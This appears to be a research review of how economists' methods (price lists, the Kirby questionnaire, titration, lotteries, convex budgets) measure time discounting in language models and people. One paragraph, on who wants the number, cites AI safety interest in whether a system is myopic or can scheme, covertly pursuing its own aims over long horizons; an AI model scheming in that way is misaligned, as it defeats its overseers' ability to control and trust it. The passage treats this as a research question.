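# Measuring time preferences and myopia in language models with the methods of experimental economics

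## Discounting, and what it means to measure it in a language model

Time discounting means giving less weight to a benefit because it comes later. Economists measure it in people by offering choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. Since 2023, researchers have put the same choices to large language models. A typical question offers $100 today or $110 in a month, labeled A and B. The model replies with one of the letters, often adding a few sentences of explanation. Researchers compute a discount rate from many such replies and compare it with the rates of other models or of human subjects.

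Impatience is only one reason to take the $100. The payer might default. Cash in hand can earn interest or cover an emergency, prices may rise in the meantime, and an extra $10 may not be worth the trouble of keeping track of a payment for a month. A language model might also choose the $100 because it tends to pick whichever option comes first, because it imitates human subjects whose answers to this question appear in its training text, or because it was told to play a student short of money. Choosing the $110 is ambiguous too. The model might be patient, but it might also calculate that no bank account pays 10% a month, or habitually choose the bigger number whatever the date.

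In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. In one trial out of 20, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month. Its explanation cited the usefulness of ready cash, the chance that the payer would default or the user would forget to claim, and the inconvenience of waiting a month for $5. None of these reasons is a preference for earlier satisfaction in itself. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the research on people, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) make this distinction by using "time discounting" for any reason for caring less about a future consequence, including uncertainty, and "time preference" only for the preference for immediate over delayed utility (the value an outcome has to the person who receives it). Choices between dated sums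 show discounting in the broad sense, so measuring time preference requires separating out the other reasons.

### Factor, rate and indifference point

If a respondent finds $100 today and $110 in a month equally good, that pair is an indifference point. *Measuring time preference* (Wang, Li and colleagues) describes measurement as using such points to find the "price" that a person puts on time. The discount factor, usually written δ, is the weight on a reward one period later relative to the same reward now. In this example it is 100/110, or about 0.91 per month. The discount rate ρ expresses the same preference as a required return, here 10% a month, so δ = 1/(1 + ρ). A higher rate means a lower factor and less patience.

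Discount rates measured over short delays look large when compounded over a year. A rate of 10% a month comes to 214% a year, since 1.1¹² is about 3.14. Some researchers define the rate differently. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) uses −ln δ, which gives 9.5% a month in this example. The difference between the definitions is negligible at low rates but substantial at high ones. The paper also distinguishes the discount rate from the interest rate, which is what savers earn or borrowers pay regardless of how patient they are.

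A single choice puts a bound on a respondent's discount rate but does not locate the indifference point. Choosing the $100 implies a rate above 10% a month, and choosing the $110 implies a rate below it. These bounds also assume that $110 is worth exactly 1.1 times as much as $100. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, possibly because they dislike waiting or because a second apple adds little to the first.

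### Three discount functions

A discount function gives the weight for every delay, whereas the discount factor gives it for only one period. Three forms dominate the literature. In each, A is the amount, D is the delay and V is the value today.

The exponential function, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937, is V = A × δ^D. Each extra period of delay reduces the value by the same proportion. The trade-off between two dates therefore depends only on the gap between them, so a plan that looks best today still looks best when the time comes to carry it out.

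The hyperbolic function, more common in psychology, is V = A / (1 + kD). The first month of waiting reduces the value by the largest proportion, and each later month reduces it by a smaller proportion than the month before. A higher k means steeper discounting.

The quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, function values an immediate reward at its full amount A and a reward delayed by D at V = A × β × δ^D. A β below 1 represents present bias by reducing the value of every delayed reward by the same proportion, regardless of the length of the delay. The δ^D term further discounts the reward at a constant rate over the delay.

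The table applies all three to the same $110. The parameters make each function agree that $110 in one month is worth $100 today.

| Value today of $110 due in | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 0.909) | $100 | $91 | $62 | $35 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.1 per month) | $100 | $92 | $69 | $50 |
| Beta-delta (β = 0.918, δ = 0.99) | $100 | $99 | $95 | $90 |

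A respondent of any of these types would refuse $105 in a month in exchange for $100 today. If both payments are a year later, the choice is between $100 in twelve months and $105 in thirteen. The exponential respondent still refuses to wait for the extra $5, but the other two now wait, the hyperbolic one by a narrow margin. This reversal distinguishes present bias, or impatience that fades with distance, from impatience in general.

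Values of k mean little without a unit of time. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports k below 0.005 for language models and about 0.013 for people, on a questionnaire that measures delay in days. With a k of 0.013, $110 in 30 days is worth about $79 today. With a k of 0.005, it is worth about $96. Someone with either value would take the $100 today, and only someone with a k below 0.0033 would wait. A model can therefore be much more patient than people on this scale and still give the same answer.

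It is an open question whether any such function describes a given model. *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026) fits the probability that a model chooses the later reward across a grid of delays and premiums. If a model discounts, that probability should rise with the premium and fall with the delay. For most of the models, including several that reason at length before answering, the fitted surfaces lacked this shape. A fitting routine will still return a k for such a model, but that k won't measure discounting.

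### Identification

Suppose two respondents both choose $100 today over $110 in a month. One is sure that the payment will arrive and has a discount factor of 0.9 a month. The other is perfectly patient but thinks that a promised payment has a 10% chance of falling through each month. Both value the $110 at $99, so repeating the question would not distinguish them. Longer delays would not help either, because impatience and doubt reduce the two valuations by the same factor, which is 0.81 after two months. From these choices, a researcher can infer only the product of the discount factor and the perceived probability of payment.

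Economists call this a failure of identification, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not separate the two explanations. Separating them requires a different question, whose answer depends on only one of the explanations. Frederick and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma. When offered 100 Dutch florins immediately or 110 in a month, 82% of respondents took the immediate sum. A second group chose between a 50% chance of 100 florins immediately and a 50% chance of 110 in a month, and only 39% took the earlier option. The wait was the same for both groups, so a fixed dislike of waiting cannot explain the drop. The immediate 100 florins appealed to the first group partly because it was certain.

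The three functions in the table are easier to tell apart. One well-chosen question about a twelve-month delay would be enough, whereas no number of questions about a one-month delay would distinguish them.

There are more rival explanations for a choice when the subject is a language model. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studies models playing games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner. A model that contributes little to a common pot may put little weight on the partner's earnings, may discount the benefits of later rounds, or may never work out what would happen in those rounds. In the paper's equations, an agent that looks one step ahead behaves exactly like one that works out the whole game and has a discount factor of zero. The paper therefore estimates all the parameters together,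 so that uncertainty about planning carries over into the estimates of what the model values.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes a prompt and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the reply is a single letter, the model might give A a probability of 73% and B a probability of 27%, and the printed letter is one sample from that distribution. Some researchers read the probabilities directly. Others estimate them by repeating the question and counting the answers. Fish and colleagues asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the repetitions. Even with 20 draws, an estimate of a true probability of 27% has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

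A setting called temperature controls how closely the draws follow the computed probabilities. At temperature 1, which Fish and colleagues used for most models, the draws follow the probabilities exactly. At 0.6, which Abels and colleagues used, a 27% chance of B shrinks to about 16%. The model's choices then look more decisive, though its valuation of the options has not changed. A percentage for a model is also a share of repeated draws from one respondent, whereas the 82% in the florin experiment is a share of people who each answered once.

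To get from probabilities to a discount rate, researchers need a rule that connects the two. A common one is

P(later) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (V_later − V_sooner))),

where s is the precision of choice. At s = 0 the answer is a coin toss, and as s grows the more valuable option wins almost every time. Identification comes up again at this point: a 27% chance of choosing the later sum fits a value gap of $5 with s = 0.2 and equally well a gap of $10 with s = 0.1. Only choices over several amounts and delays can pin down both. Abels and colleagues add that a good fit is no sign that the model computes values and then picks between them, since faulty reasoning can leave the same pattern.

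Besides stating the options, a prompt can assign the model a persona, or role to adopt, often without using the word "persona". For example, "You're making a choice for a user" puts the model in the role of an adviser, and its answer may differ from its answer to "Which do you prefer?" Abels and colleagues deliberately varied the persona, using 24 personas with different priorities and a control condition with no persona instruction.

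Many prompts also ask for reasoning before the answer, known as a chain of thought. This reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model computes the probability of A or B, so asking for it can change the choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that it increased present bias in a model with 4 billion parameters and produced unusual patience in one with 8 billion. Explanations given after the choice are even weaker evidence of how the model chose. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a transcript in which a model writes that it has no use for money and that its answer rested on "a model of common human decision-making". That may well be true, but the model generated this explanation after the answer, and it doesn't record how the answer was produced.

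Finally, a model begins each new conversation with no memory of the last, unless the software supplies one. Abels and colleagues started every game from a fresh context for this reason. Repeating a question in twenty fresh conversations gives twenty independent draws, free of the fatigue and practice that affect people. Answers given in the same conversation are not independent. One prompt in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) presents two scenarios, the second of which offers $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, and tells the model to treat them as completely separate. But the prompt requires both answers in one reply, so the model generates the second with the first already in its context.

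### Who wants the number

Economists want to measure discounting in language models partly because the models might stand in for human subjects in experiments and surveys, which would save money if the answers matched. Early results were discouraging. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, chose by date and compared amounts only when both options fell at the same time, so no finite discount rate describes its choices. Its successor, GPT-4, did trade delay against money, at estimated rates of roughly 170% to 220% a year. At 200%, a dollar a year away is worth 33 cents today. The human benchmark is also unsteady. Cheung finds that the field still has no gold standard of measurement, and the studies that Frederick and colleagues collected gave annual rates from −6% to infinity, so almost any rate from a model will resemble some published human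 rate.

People who deploy AI advisers have a more practical interest in discounting, because users who ask a model to handle purchases or savings rarely say how heavily to discount later rewards, and the model's own tendency may fill the gap. Fish and colleagues tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025, and the fitted rates for a one-year wait ranged from 3.3% for GPT-4.1 to 12.0% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. With continuous compounding, GPT-4.1 would give up $100 now for a little over $103 in a year, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview would require nearly $113, a difference that could matter to a client. It is less certain that these rates carry over to a model's other decisions. Evidence from humans suggests caution, since Cohen and colleagues report that measures of time preference and self-regulation almost always explain less than 5% of the variation between people in real behaviour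 that involves such trade-offs.

AI safety researchers ask how far ahead a system's aims extend. Rios-Sialer and colleagues note that a myopic system poses different risks from one that can scheme, that is, covertly pursue its own aims, over long horizons. A discount rate does not measure this directly, because myopia can mean either indifference to later consequences or a failure to consider them, and a question about $110 in a month does not distinguish between the two. The discount factor in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its outputs, does not provide the answer either. Engineers choose that factor before training starts to set how the training procedure weighs rewards, and the finished model may treat dated sums of money quite differently.

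## How choices are turned into a discount rate

A single choice gives only an upper or a lower bound on a respondent's discount rate, so researchers ask more questions until they have both. They have used price lists, the 27-item Kirby questionnaire and titration with language models. Each method has its own scoring rule, and the same model can appear patient under one and impatient under another.

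### The price list

A price list is an ordered set of choices in which one amount changes from row to row. Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger (2015) gave several such lists to 64 students in *Measuring time preferences: A comparison of experimental methods*. On one list, the later payment was always $20 in 35 days, while the payment today fell from $19 to $18, $17, $16, $14 and $11. Someone with a stable discount rate takes the payment today in the upper rows and switches to the later payment further down.

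Suppose a student prefers $17 today to $20 in 35 days, but prefers the $20 to $16 today. To that student, $20 in 35 days is worth between $16 and $17 today. If value is proportional to amount, the discount factor for 35 days lies between 16/20 and 17/20, or 0.80 and 0.85. A year contains about 10.4 periods of 35 days, so the annual discount rate lies between 445% and 925%. The range is wide, even though the two offers differ by only $1, because compounding over a year magnifies small differences over short delays. We can't tell from these choices where in the range the student's rate falls. Some researchers report the midpoint. Andreoni and colleagues used maximum likelihood, which finds the discount rate and the amount of random error that make the observed choices most probable.

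The brackets at the two ends of the list are open-ended. A student who waits in every row has a 35-day factor above 0.95, which fits any annual rate below 71%, including zero. A student who never waits has a factor below 0.55, so the list sets no upper limit on the annual rate.

Some human respondents also switch more than once, taking the money today, then waiting, then taking the money today again. No single discount rate fits those answers. Researchers commonly exclude such people, as Andreoni and colleagues note, although any theory that allows for random error predicts some multiple switching. Andreoni and colleagues excluded five students, all for switching more than once on an accompanying list of gambles, and then checked their main estimates with the multiple switchers included.

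Respondents without a firm indifference point may switch near the middle of the list, where neither option looks extreme. The estimate then depends on which amounts the researcher put there. Switching at the fourth row of the list above gives a factor between 0.80 and 0.85. If the amounts had been $18, $15, $12, $9, $6 and $3, switching at the same row would have given a factor between 0.45 and 0.60. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013) compared methods in *How to measure time preferences* and found that the size and order of the options can influence the rates that people reveal. Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues (2019), who review this research in *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt*, add that options corresponding to very high discount rates elicit higher rates.

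Respondents can instead fill in the amount that would make the two options equally good, a method called matching. They have no list to guide their answers, but Becker and colleagues report that matching produces lower discount rates than choosing does. Matching isn't clearly more accurate, since Hardisty and colleagues found that people understood choices more easily and that choices better predicted consequential behaviour such as smoking.

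Different methods can give different discount rates even for the same people. For the 58 students whom Andreoni and colleagues kept in their analysis, the price lists alone gave an annual rate of 102%. Correcting the lists for utility curvature, estimated from the gambles, lowered the rate to 47%. A convex time budget, in which the students divided money between two dates, gave 74%, with a standard error of 39 percentage points. Methods sometimes agree. Angerer, Lergetporer and colleagues (2015), in *How to measure time preferences in children*, gave 561 children both a choice list and a single investment decision, and the two produced similar averages and correlated results. But because methods can differ, judging whether a rate is high or low requires a benchmark from the same method.

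### Twelve models and eight rows

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki and colleagues gave a price list to 12 language models from 2024 and 2025, two each from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and Alibaba. Each of the list's eight rows offered a choice between option A, a payment in one week, and option B, 20 cents in four weeks. Option A fell by one cent per row, from 20 cents in the first to 13 cents in the eighth. Each model was to answer with only the number of the row in which it would first switch to B.

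An answer of 2 means the model prefers 20 cents in one week to 20 cents in four, but prefers 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents in one. Its discount factor over the three-week gap is therefore between 0.95 and 1. A year has about 17.3 three-week periods, and 20/19 raised to that power is about 2.43, so the annual discount rate could be anything from 0 to about 143%. At 5% a year, 20 cents is worth 19.94 cents three weeks earlier. At 20% it is worth 19.79 cents, and at 100% it is worth 19.22 cents. All of these exceed 19 cents, so a model with any of these discount rates would answer 2.

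| First row in which the model chooses B | Discount factor over three weeks | Annual discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 to 1 | 0 to 143% |
| 3 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 143% to 521% |
| 4 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 521% to 1,573% |
| 5 | 0.80 to 0.85 | 1,573% to 4,684% |
| 6 | 0.75 to 0.80 | 4,684% to about 14,500% |
| 7 | 0.70 to 0.75 | about 14,500% to 48,300% |
| 8 | 0.65 to 0.70 | about 48,300% to 175,000% |

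The one-year rates that Fish and colleagues fitted to their models, from 3.3% to 12.0%, all belong in the top line, so the list can't detect differences of that size. Mazyaki and colleagues convert the answers into discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, so even a perfectly patient model scores no higher than 0.95, which is equivalent to a discount rate of 143% a year.

The prompt demands a number from 1 to 8, so a model that would choose A in every row can't say so. The format also hides multiple switching. If the same model answered the eight questions separately, it might wait when offered 18 cents and refuse to wait when offered 16, but a single number always looks consistent.

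The researchers ran the list with each of a dozen instructions placed before it. Some assigned the model an identity, such as a man, a woman, an AI assistant, a finance minister or a resident of Iran, the USA or Europe. One described a national disaster with scarce resources. Two others told the model to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". The paper's main measure is the difference between the average discount factors under these two instructions. This difference can be at most 0.33.

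Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came close to that maximum. GPT-4o discounted more, not less, when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 each gave the same answer in every trial, while the answers of GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model varied widely. The two responsive models also became more patient in the role of finance minister and less patient in the disaster scenario. Location did not affect the answers of any of the 12 models.

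The results for DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini are good evidence that these models can follow an instruction about time by choosing from the appropriate end of a list, but they don't show what either model prefers without the instruction. The failures are harder to interpret because a more patient respondent gives a lower number. A model that associated "future-oriented" with a higher number would therefore look impatient, which might be what happened with GPT-4o. Asking the eight questions one at a time would show whether it was.

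After the experiment, the researchers asked some of the models to explain their answers. DeepSeek had answered 7, but it answered 5 when shown the list again. According to the table, this change lowered its annual discount rate from at least 14,500% to at most 4,684%. It described both answers as plausible for a human and added that most people switch between questions 4 and 7. Alibaba's Qwen3 answered 5 and then 4, and gave a similar explanation. Gemini answered 6 and cited a 33% return over three weeks as its threshold. Another model described 20 cents in four weeks as "slightly larger" than 20 cents in one week. The Gemini and Qwen models often declined to choose.

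The models' explanations suggest a way to test for drift towards the middle. If the amounts fell by two cents a row instead of one, a model with a real indifference point would switch at the same amount, in an earlier row. A model that chose its row based on where people usually switch in such lists would probably stay near the same row, and its apparent discount rate would rise steeply.

### The Kirby questionnaire

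Kris Kirby, Nancy Petry and Warren Bickel used the 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire in 1999 to compare heroin users with people who did not use drugs. Each item offers a sum today or a larger sum after a delay of between 7 and 186 days. The scoring assumes hyperbolic discounting, V = A / (1 + kD). Setting V equal to the sum on offer today and solving for k gives the value at which a respondent would find the two options equally good:

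k = (A/V − 1) / D

One item offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days. The two options are worth the same to a respondent whose k is (55/54 − 1)/117, or about 0.00016 per day. A respondent who takes the $54 has a higher k, and one who waits has a lower k. Another item offers $31 today or $85 in 7 days. The same calculation, (85/31 − 1)/7, gives a k of about 0.25 per day, so a respondent who waits for the $85 has a k below 0.25.

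Most people would take the $54 and wait for the $85, which places their k in a range whose top is about 1,600 times its bottom. The other items divide up that range. The full set comes in three groups of nine, with small, medium and large later rewards, because people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. Nine items across that range have k values about 2.5 times apart on average. If someone's choices within a group switch between two neighbouring items, the score is the geometric midpoint of the two items' k values (the square root of their product). *Stress hormones predict hyperbolic time-discount rates six months later in adults* (Takahashi, Shinada and colleagues, 2010) follows the usual procedure of taking the geometric mean of the three group scores. The result is still uncertain because each group score stands for a range. A k of 0.0016 in one group, for example, means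 roughly "between 0.001 and 0.0025".

When a respondent makes the same choice on all 27 items, k is set by convention. *Dimensions of Impulsivity in Gambling Disorder* assigns a k of 0.25 to anyone who always takes the money today and 0 to anyone who always waits, but the true k could be far higher in the first case and anything below 0.00016 in the second. Always waiting takes less patience than these values suggest, because even the item with the lowest return, $54 today or $55 in 117 days, pays about 6% a year. A respondent who only compared each item with a 4% savings account would wait every time.

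When the answers do not switch cleanly, the scoring rule selects the k that agrees with the most answers. The consistency score is the share of answers that agree with that k. In *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?*, which used a related task with goods and money, Yamamoto, McDonald and Read (2025) excluded people who scored below 50%, reasoning that such a score strongly suggests random answers. That threshold would be too lenient for the Kirby questionnaire. Because k is chosen to fit the answers, someone who tossed a coin for all 27 items would score a little over 60% on average.

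A high consistency score does not establish that the respondent discounts hyperbolically, or even looks at the dates. Items with larger premiums generally have shorter delays (2% for 117 days, 83% for 20 days, 174% for 7 days). Someone who ignored the delays and waited for any premium of at least 20% would therefore answer with perfect consistency and get a k of about 0.0016. In practice, k closely tracks how often the respondent waits. *Addictive use of digital devices in young children* reports a correlation of −0.98 between the proportion of later choices and the logarithm of k. This matters little for ranking people by patience, the questionnaire's main purpose, but it matters more for a language model, which might habitually choose the larger number.

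### Titration

Titration adjusts one amount until the respondent's choice flips. *An exploration of relationships between associative and non-associative measures of inhibition* describes a version in which the later reward is always £1,000. The immediate reward starts at £5 and rises through £100, £250, £550, £800, £950 and £990 to £1,000, stopping when the participant takes it. A second run starts at £1,000 and works down. If a participant refuses £800 but accepts £950 when the delay is 30 days, the indifference point lies between those amounts, and k lies between 0.0018 and 0.0083. The researchers average the results of the upward and downward runs to offset any bias from the starting amount. They do this for five delays, from a week to two years, and fit one hyperbolic curve to the five indifference points.

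Titration holds the delay fixed while changing the premium, so it gives a separate k for each delay. These values should roughly agree if the respondent discounts hyperbolically. The person who waits for any 20% premium, and whose answers look orderly on the Kirby questionnaire, would have a k of 0.029 at 7 days and 0.0011 at 186 days.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues applied titration to the Kirby items. They kept each item's immediate sum and delay, and varied the later sum to find the amount at which the model changed its answer. They used a binary search, in which each question halves the remaining range, and capped the later sum at 20 times the immediate sum. The cap is the same multiple for every item, so the bound it puts on k depends on the delay. Refusing the capped sum implies a k above 2.7 if the delay is 7 days, but only above 0.10 if it is 186 days. Binary search also assumes that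 the model's answer changes only once as the later sum rises. If the model switches back and forth, the search will find one switch and miss the others.

### One model, two values of k

The main subjects were two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The software always took the most probable next word, so each prompt had only one answer. Even the default prompt included a persona, a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. An alternative prompt described a 36-year-old who had used heroin for about eight years and was in outpatient treatment, matching the typical heroin user in the 1999 study. In one condition the model replied with only "now" or "later", and in the other it wrote a short chain of thought first.

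On the questionnaire with one-word replies, the models looked very patient. Under the default persona, k was 0.0025 for the 4B model and 0.0016 for the 8B model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave the questionnaire to Claude and Gemini, and both scored 0.0016. People without a drug habit scored 0.013. Even a k of 0.0016 implies requiring a 58% premium to wait a year. The answers were clearly not random, since the assigned k fitted 24 of the 27 answers (89%) for the 4B model and 25 (93%) for each of the other three. But a respondent who waits whenever the premium is at least 20%, whatever the delay, would also score 0.0016, so the questionnaire alone can't show how far the models' answers depended on the delays.

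The heroin persona raised k to 0.0041 in the 4B model and 0.0025 in the 8B model. The paper compares this increase, by a factor of about 1.6, with the roughly twofold difference between heroin users and other people. The change is in the same direction as the human difference, but it is smaller than the average gap between neighbouring items in a reward group, so a few changed answers could account for it.

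Titration gave a very different picture. The table shows all eight conditions; the questionnaire scores are for one-word replies only.

| Model and persona | Reply | k from questionnaire | Items with a flip, out of 27 | Median k from titration | Mean k from titration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, default | one word | 0.0025 | 26 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| 4B, heroin | one word | 0.0041 | 24 | 0.033 | 0.088 |
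| 8B, default | one word | 0.0016 | 8 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| 8B, heroin | one word | 0.0025 | 9 | 0.002 | 0.039 |
| 4B, default | reasoning first | – | 10 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| 4B, heroin | reasoning first | – | 3 | 0.117 | 0.226 |
| 8B, default | reasoning first | – | 12 | 0.046 | 0.086 |
| 8B, heroin | reasoning first | – | 13 | 0.012 | 0.051 |

For the 4B model with the default persona, titration gives a median k seven times as high as the questionnaire does, and a mean 30 times as high. A respondent with a k of 0.0025, offered $47 today or a larger sum in 160 days, would choose to wait if the larger sum were more than about $66. With a k of 0.018, the larger sum would have to be more than about $182.

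Part of the gap comes from averaging. The item with the highest k in this condition, 0.657, contributes a third of the mean. The questionnaire's scoring rule would count that item as one inconsistent answer, however extreme it was. A rule that ignores delay would also scatter the titration results, but a 20% rule could not produce a k above 0.03, so it does not explain values like 0.657.

Asking for reasoning made the 4B model refuse almost any offer of delayed money. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing the usefulness of immediate cash. At a lower offer of $85, it had cited "potential inflation", which could hardly matter over seven days. With the heroin persona, it took the money today on most items even when the delayed amount was 20 times as large, preferring $20 today to $400 in a week, and sometimes gave no reason. The immediate option in every Kirby item is due today, so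 the items can't distinguish present bias from steep discounting at all dates. The paper's description of such refusals as extreme present bias is therefore too strong in the terminology of this report.

This last condition did produce a flip on three items, but these are no more reassuring. On one, the model chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait for $925. Its stated reasons were almost identical both times and supported only taking the money today. The flip at $925 implies a k of 0.117, which is also the median for the condition, so the figure in the table depends on an answer that contradicts the model's stated reasons.

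When it reasoned first, the 8B model with the heroin persona instead chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items. It often used the language of addiction treatment, as in "Delaying gratification might help me stay focused on my recovery." On one item it chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had the same $54 immediately.

These answers also change what a missing flip means. The paper interprets it as a refusal to wait for any amount. But in this condition 14 items had no flip, and the model had chosen the immediate money on only five of the original 27, so on at least nine of the 14 it had already chosen to wait for the original amount. Either it would wait even without a premium, as it did with the $54, or it changed its answer when the reward grew. The titration averages leave out all items without a flip, whether the model always waits or never does. For the 8B model with the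 default persona, that leaves eight of the 27 items.

It is therefore hard to treat either k as a property of the model. The questionnaire score describes how often the model waits on 27 particular items. It could be called a discount parameter if it also predicted where the model's choices flip when the amounts change, but it does not do so for the 4B model, the only one with a flip on nearly every item. The titration result does not correct the questionnaire either, because values that range this widely do not describe a single hyperbolic curve. A related test by the same team, on investment choices by 30 models, examines how much option order adds to such instability.

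The choice of method affects the comparison with people most. The 4B model discounts about one-fifth as steeply as the human controls on the questionnaire, but slightly more steeply than they do when measured by its median k from titration. The human figure of 0.013 comes from the questionnaire, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not run the titration on people. Their finding that language models discount several times less steeply than humans therefore holds only for the 27 original items, which are the only evidence for Claude and Gemini.

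## Separating patience from utility curvature and risk attitudes

The scoring rules in the previous section assume linear utility, meaning that value is proportional to the amount of money. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, which economists call utility curvature, waiting for a larger payment is less rewarding. A person with curved utility will therefore refuse some offers to wait that an equally patient person with linear utility would accept. A calculation that ignores curvature attributes these refusals entirely to impatience.

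### How curvature inflates a discount rate

Suppose someone finds $100 now and $150 in a year equally good. If u(A) is the utility of an amount A and δ is the discount factor over the year, then

u(100) = δ × u(150).

The same answer implies different discount rates under different utility functions. If utility is proportional to money, δ is 100/150, or 0.67, and the discount rate is 50%. If utility is the square root of money, δ is 10/12.25, or 0.82, and the rate is about 22%.

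The square root is one member of a family, u(A) = A^α. An α of 1 makes utility linear, and a lower α makes it more curved. If R is the rate that a researcher computes by treating utility as linear, the rate ρ that corrects for curvature is given by

1 + ρ = (1 + R)^α.

With continuous compounding, the corrected rate is α times the uncorrected one, so differences in curvature can affect comparisons between models. In *EconEvals*, the one-year rates are 3.3% for GPT-4.1 and 12.0% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. If GPT-4.1 had linear utility and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an α of 0.275, curvature would explain the whole difference.

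Under this formula, the ratio of the two amounts at the indifference point is δ^(D/α), where D is the delay. A patient respondent with strongly curved utility and an impatient one with linear utility can therefore give identical answers at every amount and delay, so a longer price list would not distinguish them. That requires a different kind of question, and economists have developed three main kinds.

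### Lotteries alongside dated choices

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, asked a sample of Danish adults to choose between lotteries and between payments on different dates. The lottery choices reveal curvature because a person who gets little utility from extra money will also be reluctant to gamble for it.

The standard lottery list comes from a 2002 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury. As Wang and colleagues describe it, every row offers a safe option that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky option that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. Someone who cares only about the average payout switches to the risky option in the fifth row. Someone with square-root utility waits until the seventh. At the chance p where the two options are equally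 good,

p × u(2.00) + (1 − p) × u(1.60) = p × u(3.85) + (1 − p) × u(0.10).

This equation contains no dates, so it determines α alone. With α known, the dated choices determine δ. Andersen and colleagues estimated α and δ together by maximum likelihood. The annual discount rate estimated from their Danish data was 25.1% with linear utility and 10.1% with the estimated α of 0.259.

The correction depends on the assumption that the same curve governs gambles and delays. It also depends on how much money the respondent has apart from the experiment, because an extra $100 matters less to someone who is already spending a lot. Andersen and colleagues added 118 kroner (about $25) to each payment, the average daily consumption in Denmark. If B is this background amount, the condition for indifference in the earlier example becomes

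u(B + 100) − u(B) = δ × [u(B + 150) − u(B)].

With square-root utility and a B of $25, the discount rate is 33% rather than 22%. A language model has no daily spending, so a researcher who applies this correction to one has to choose B without data.

### Dividing a budget between two dates

With a price list, respondents must take all of the money on one date. People with curved utility might prefer some on each date, and the amount they would move between dates shows how curved their utility is. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, therefore let people divide the money between the two dates. In a typical question, a student had 100 tokens, each worth 16 cents on the sooner date or 20 cents on the later one. Each dollar taken sooner meant giving up $1.25 later, a gross interest rate (1 + r) of 1.25.

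Let x be the sooner payment and y the later one. If utility is A^α with α below 1, there is no background spending and the sooner date is not today, the best division satisfies

x / y = (δ^D × (1 + r))^(1/(α − 1)).

A student whose discount factor over the whole delay, δ^D, is 0.9 would put every token on the later date if utility were linear. With an α of 0.92, the student would do best to put about 22 tokens on the sooner date, and with an α of 0.5, about 50. Changing the interest rate while the delay stays fixed shows how willing the student is to move money between dates, which determines α. Changing the delay while the interest rate stays fixed then determines δ.

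Andreoni and Sprenger gave 45 such budgets to each of 97 students at the University of California, San Diego, with delays of 35 to 98 days. In the pooled data, the annual discount rate was 30%, with a standard error of about six percentage points, and α was 0.92. The estimates were again sensitive to background spending. The same statistical method gave a rate of 37% and an α of 0.90 with a background of zero, and a rate of 25% and an α of 0.71 with the students' own reported spending of about $7 a day.

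The same students also completed price lists and lotteries, so the methods can be compared directly. The table's figures for the San Diego students are medians across individuals, so the budget row differs from the pooled estimate.

| Respondents | Method | α | Annual discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish adults | price lists, linear utility | 1 (assumed) | 25% |
| Danish adults | price lists and lotteries | 0.26 | 10% |
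| San Diego students | price lists, linear utility | 1 (assumed) | 137% |
| San Diego students | price lists and lotteries | 0.51 | 33% |
| San Diego students | convex time budgets | 0.97 | 41% |

The lottery correction and the budgets give the San Diego students similar discount rates, both far below 137%, but the lotteries suggest strong utility curvature, whereas the budgets suggest almost none. The curvature measured with the budgets, an α of 0.97, would lower a rate of 137% only to about 130%, so most of the gap between the price lists and the budgets must come from some other difference in how the students responded to the two formats.

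### Questions in which utility cancels out

It is also possible to measure discounting without estimating curvature at all. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Discounting Without Measuring Utility*, offer the same payment repeatedly over different stretches of time. In one example, a person finds €10 a week during weeks 11 to 20 exactly as good as €10 a week during weeks 42 to 52. If D(t) is the weight on a payment in week t, then

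[D(11) + … + D(20)] × u(10) = [D(42) + … + D(52)] × u(10).

The u(10) on each side cancels, whatever the shape of the utility function. The later stretch has eleven payments and the earlier one has ten, so this person requires one extra payment to wait about 31 weeks. If the discount rate is constant, it is roughly 0.3% a week, or 17% a year.

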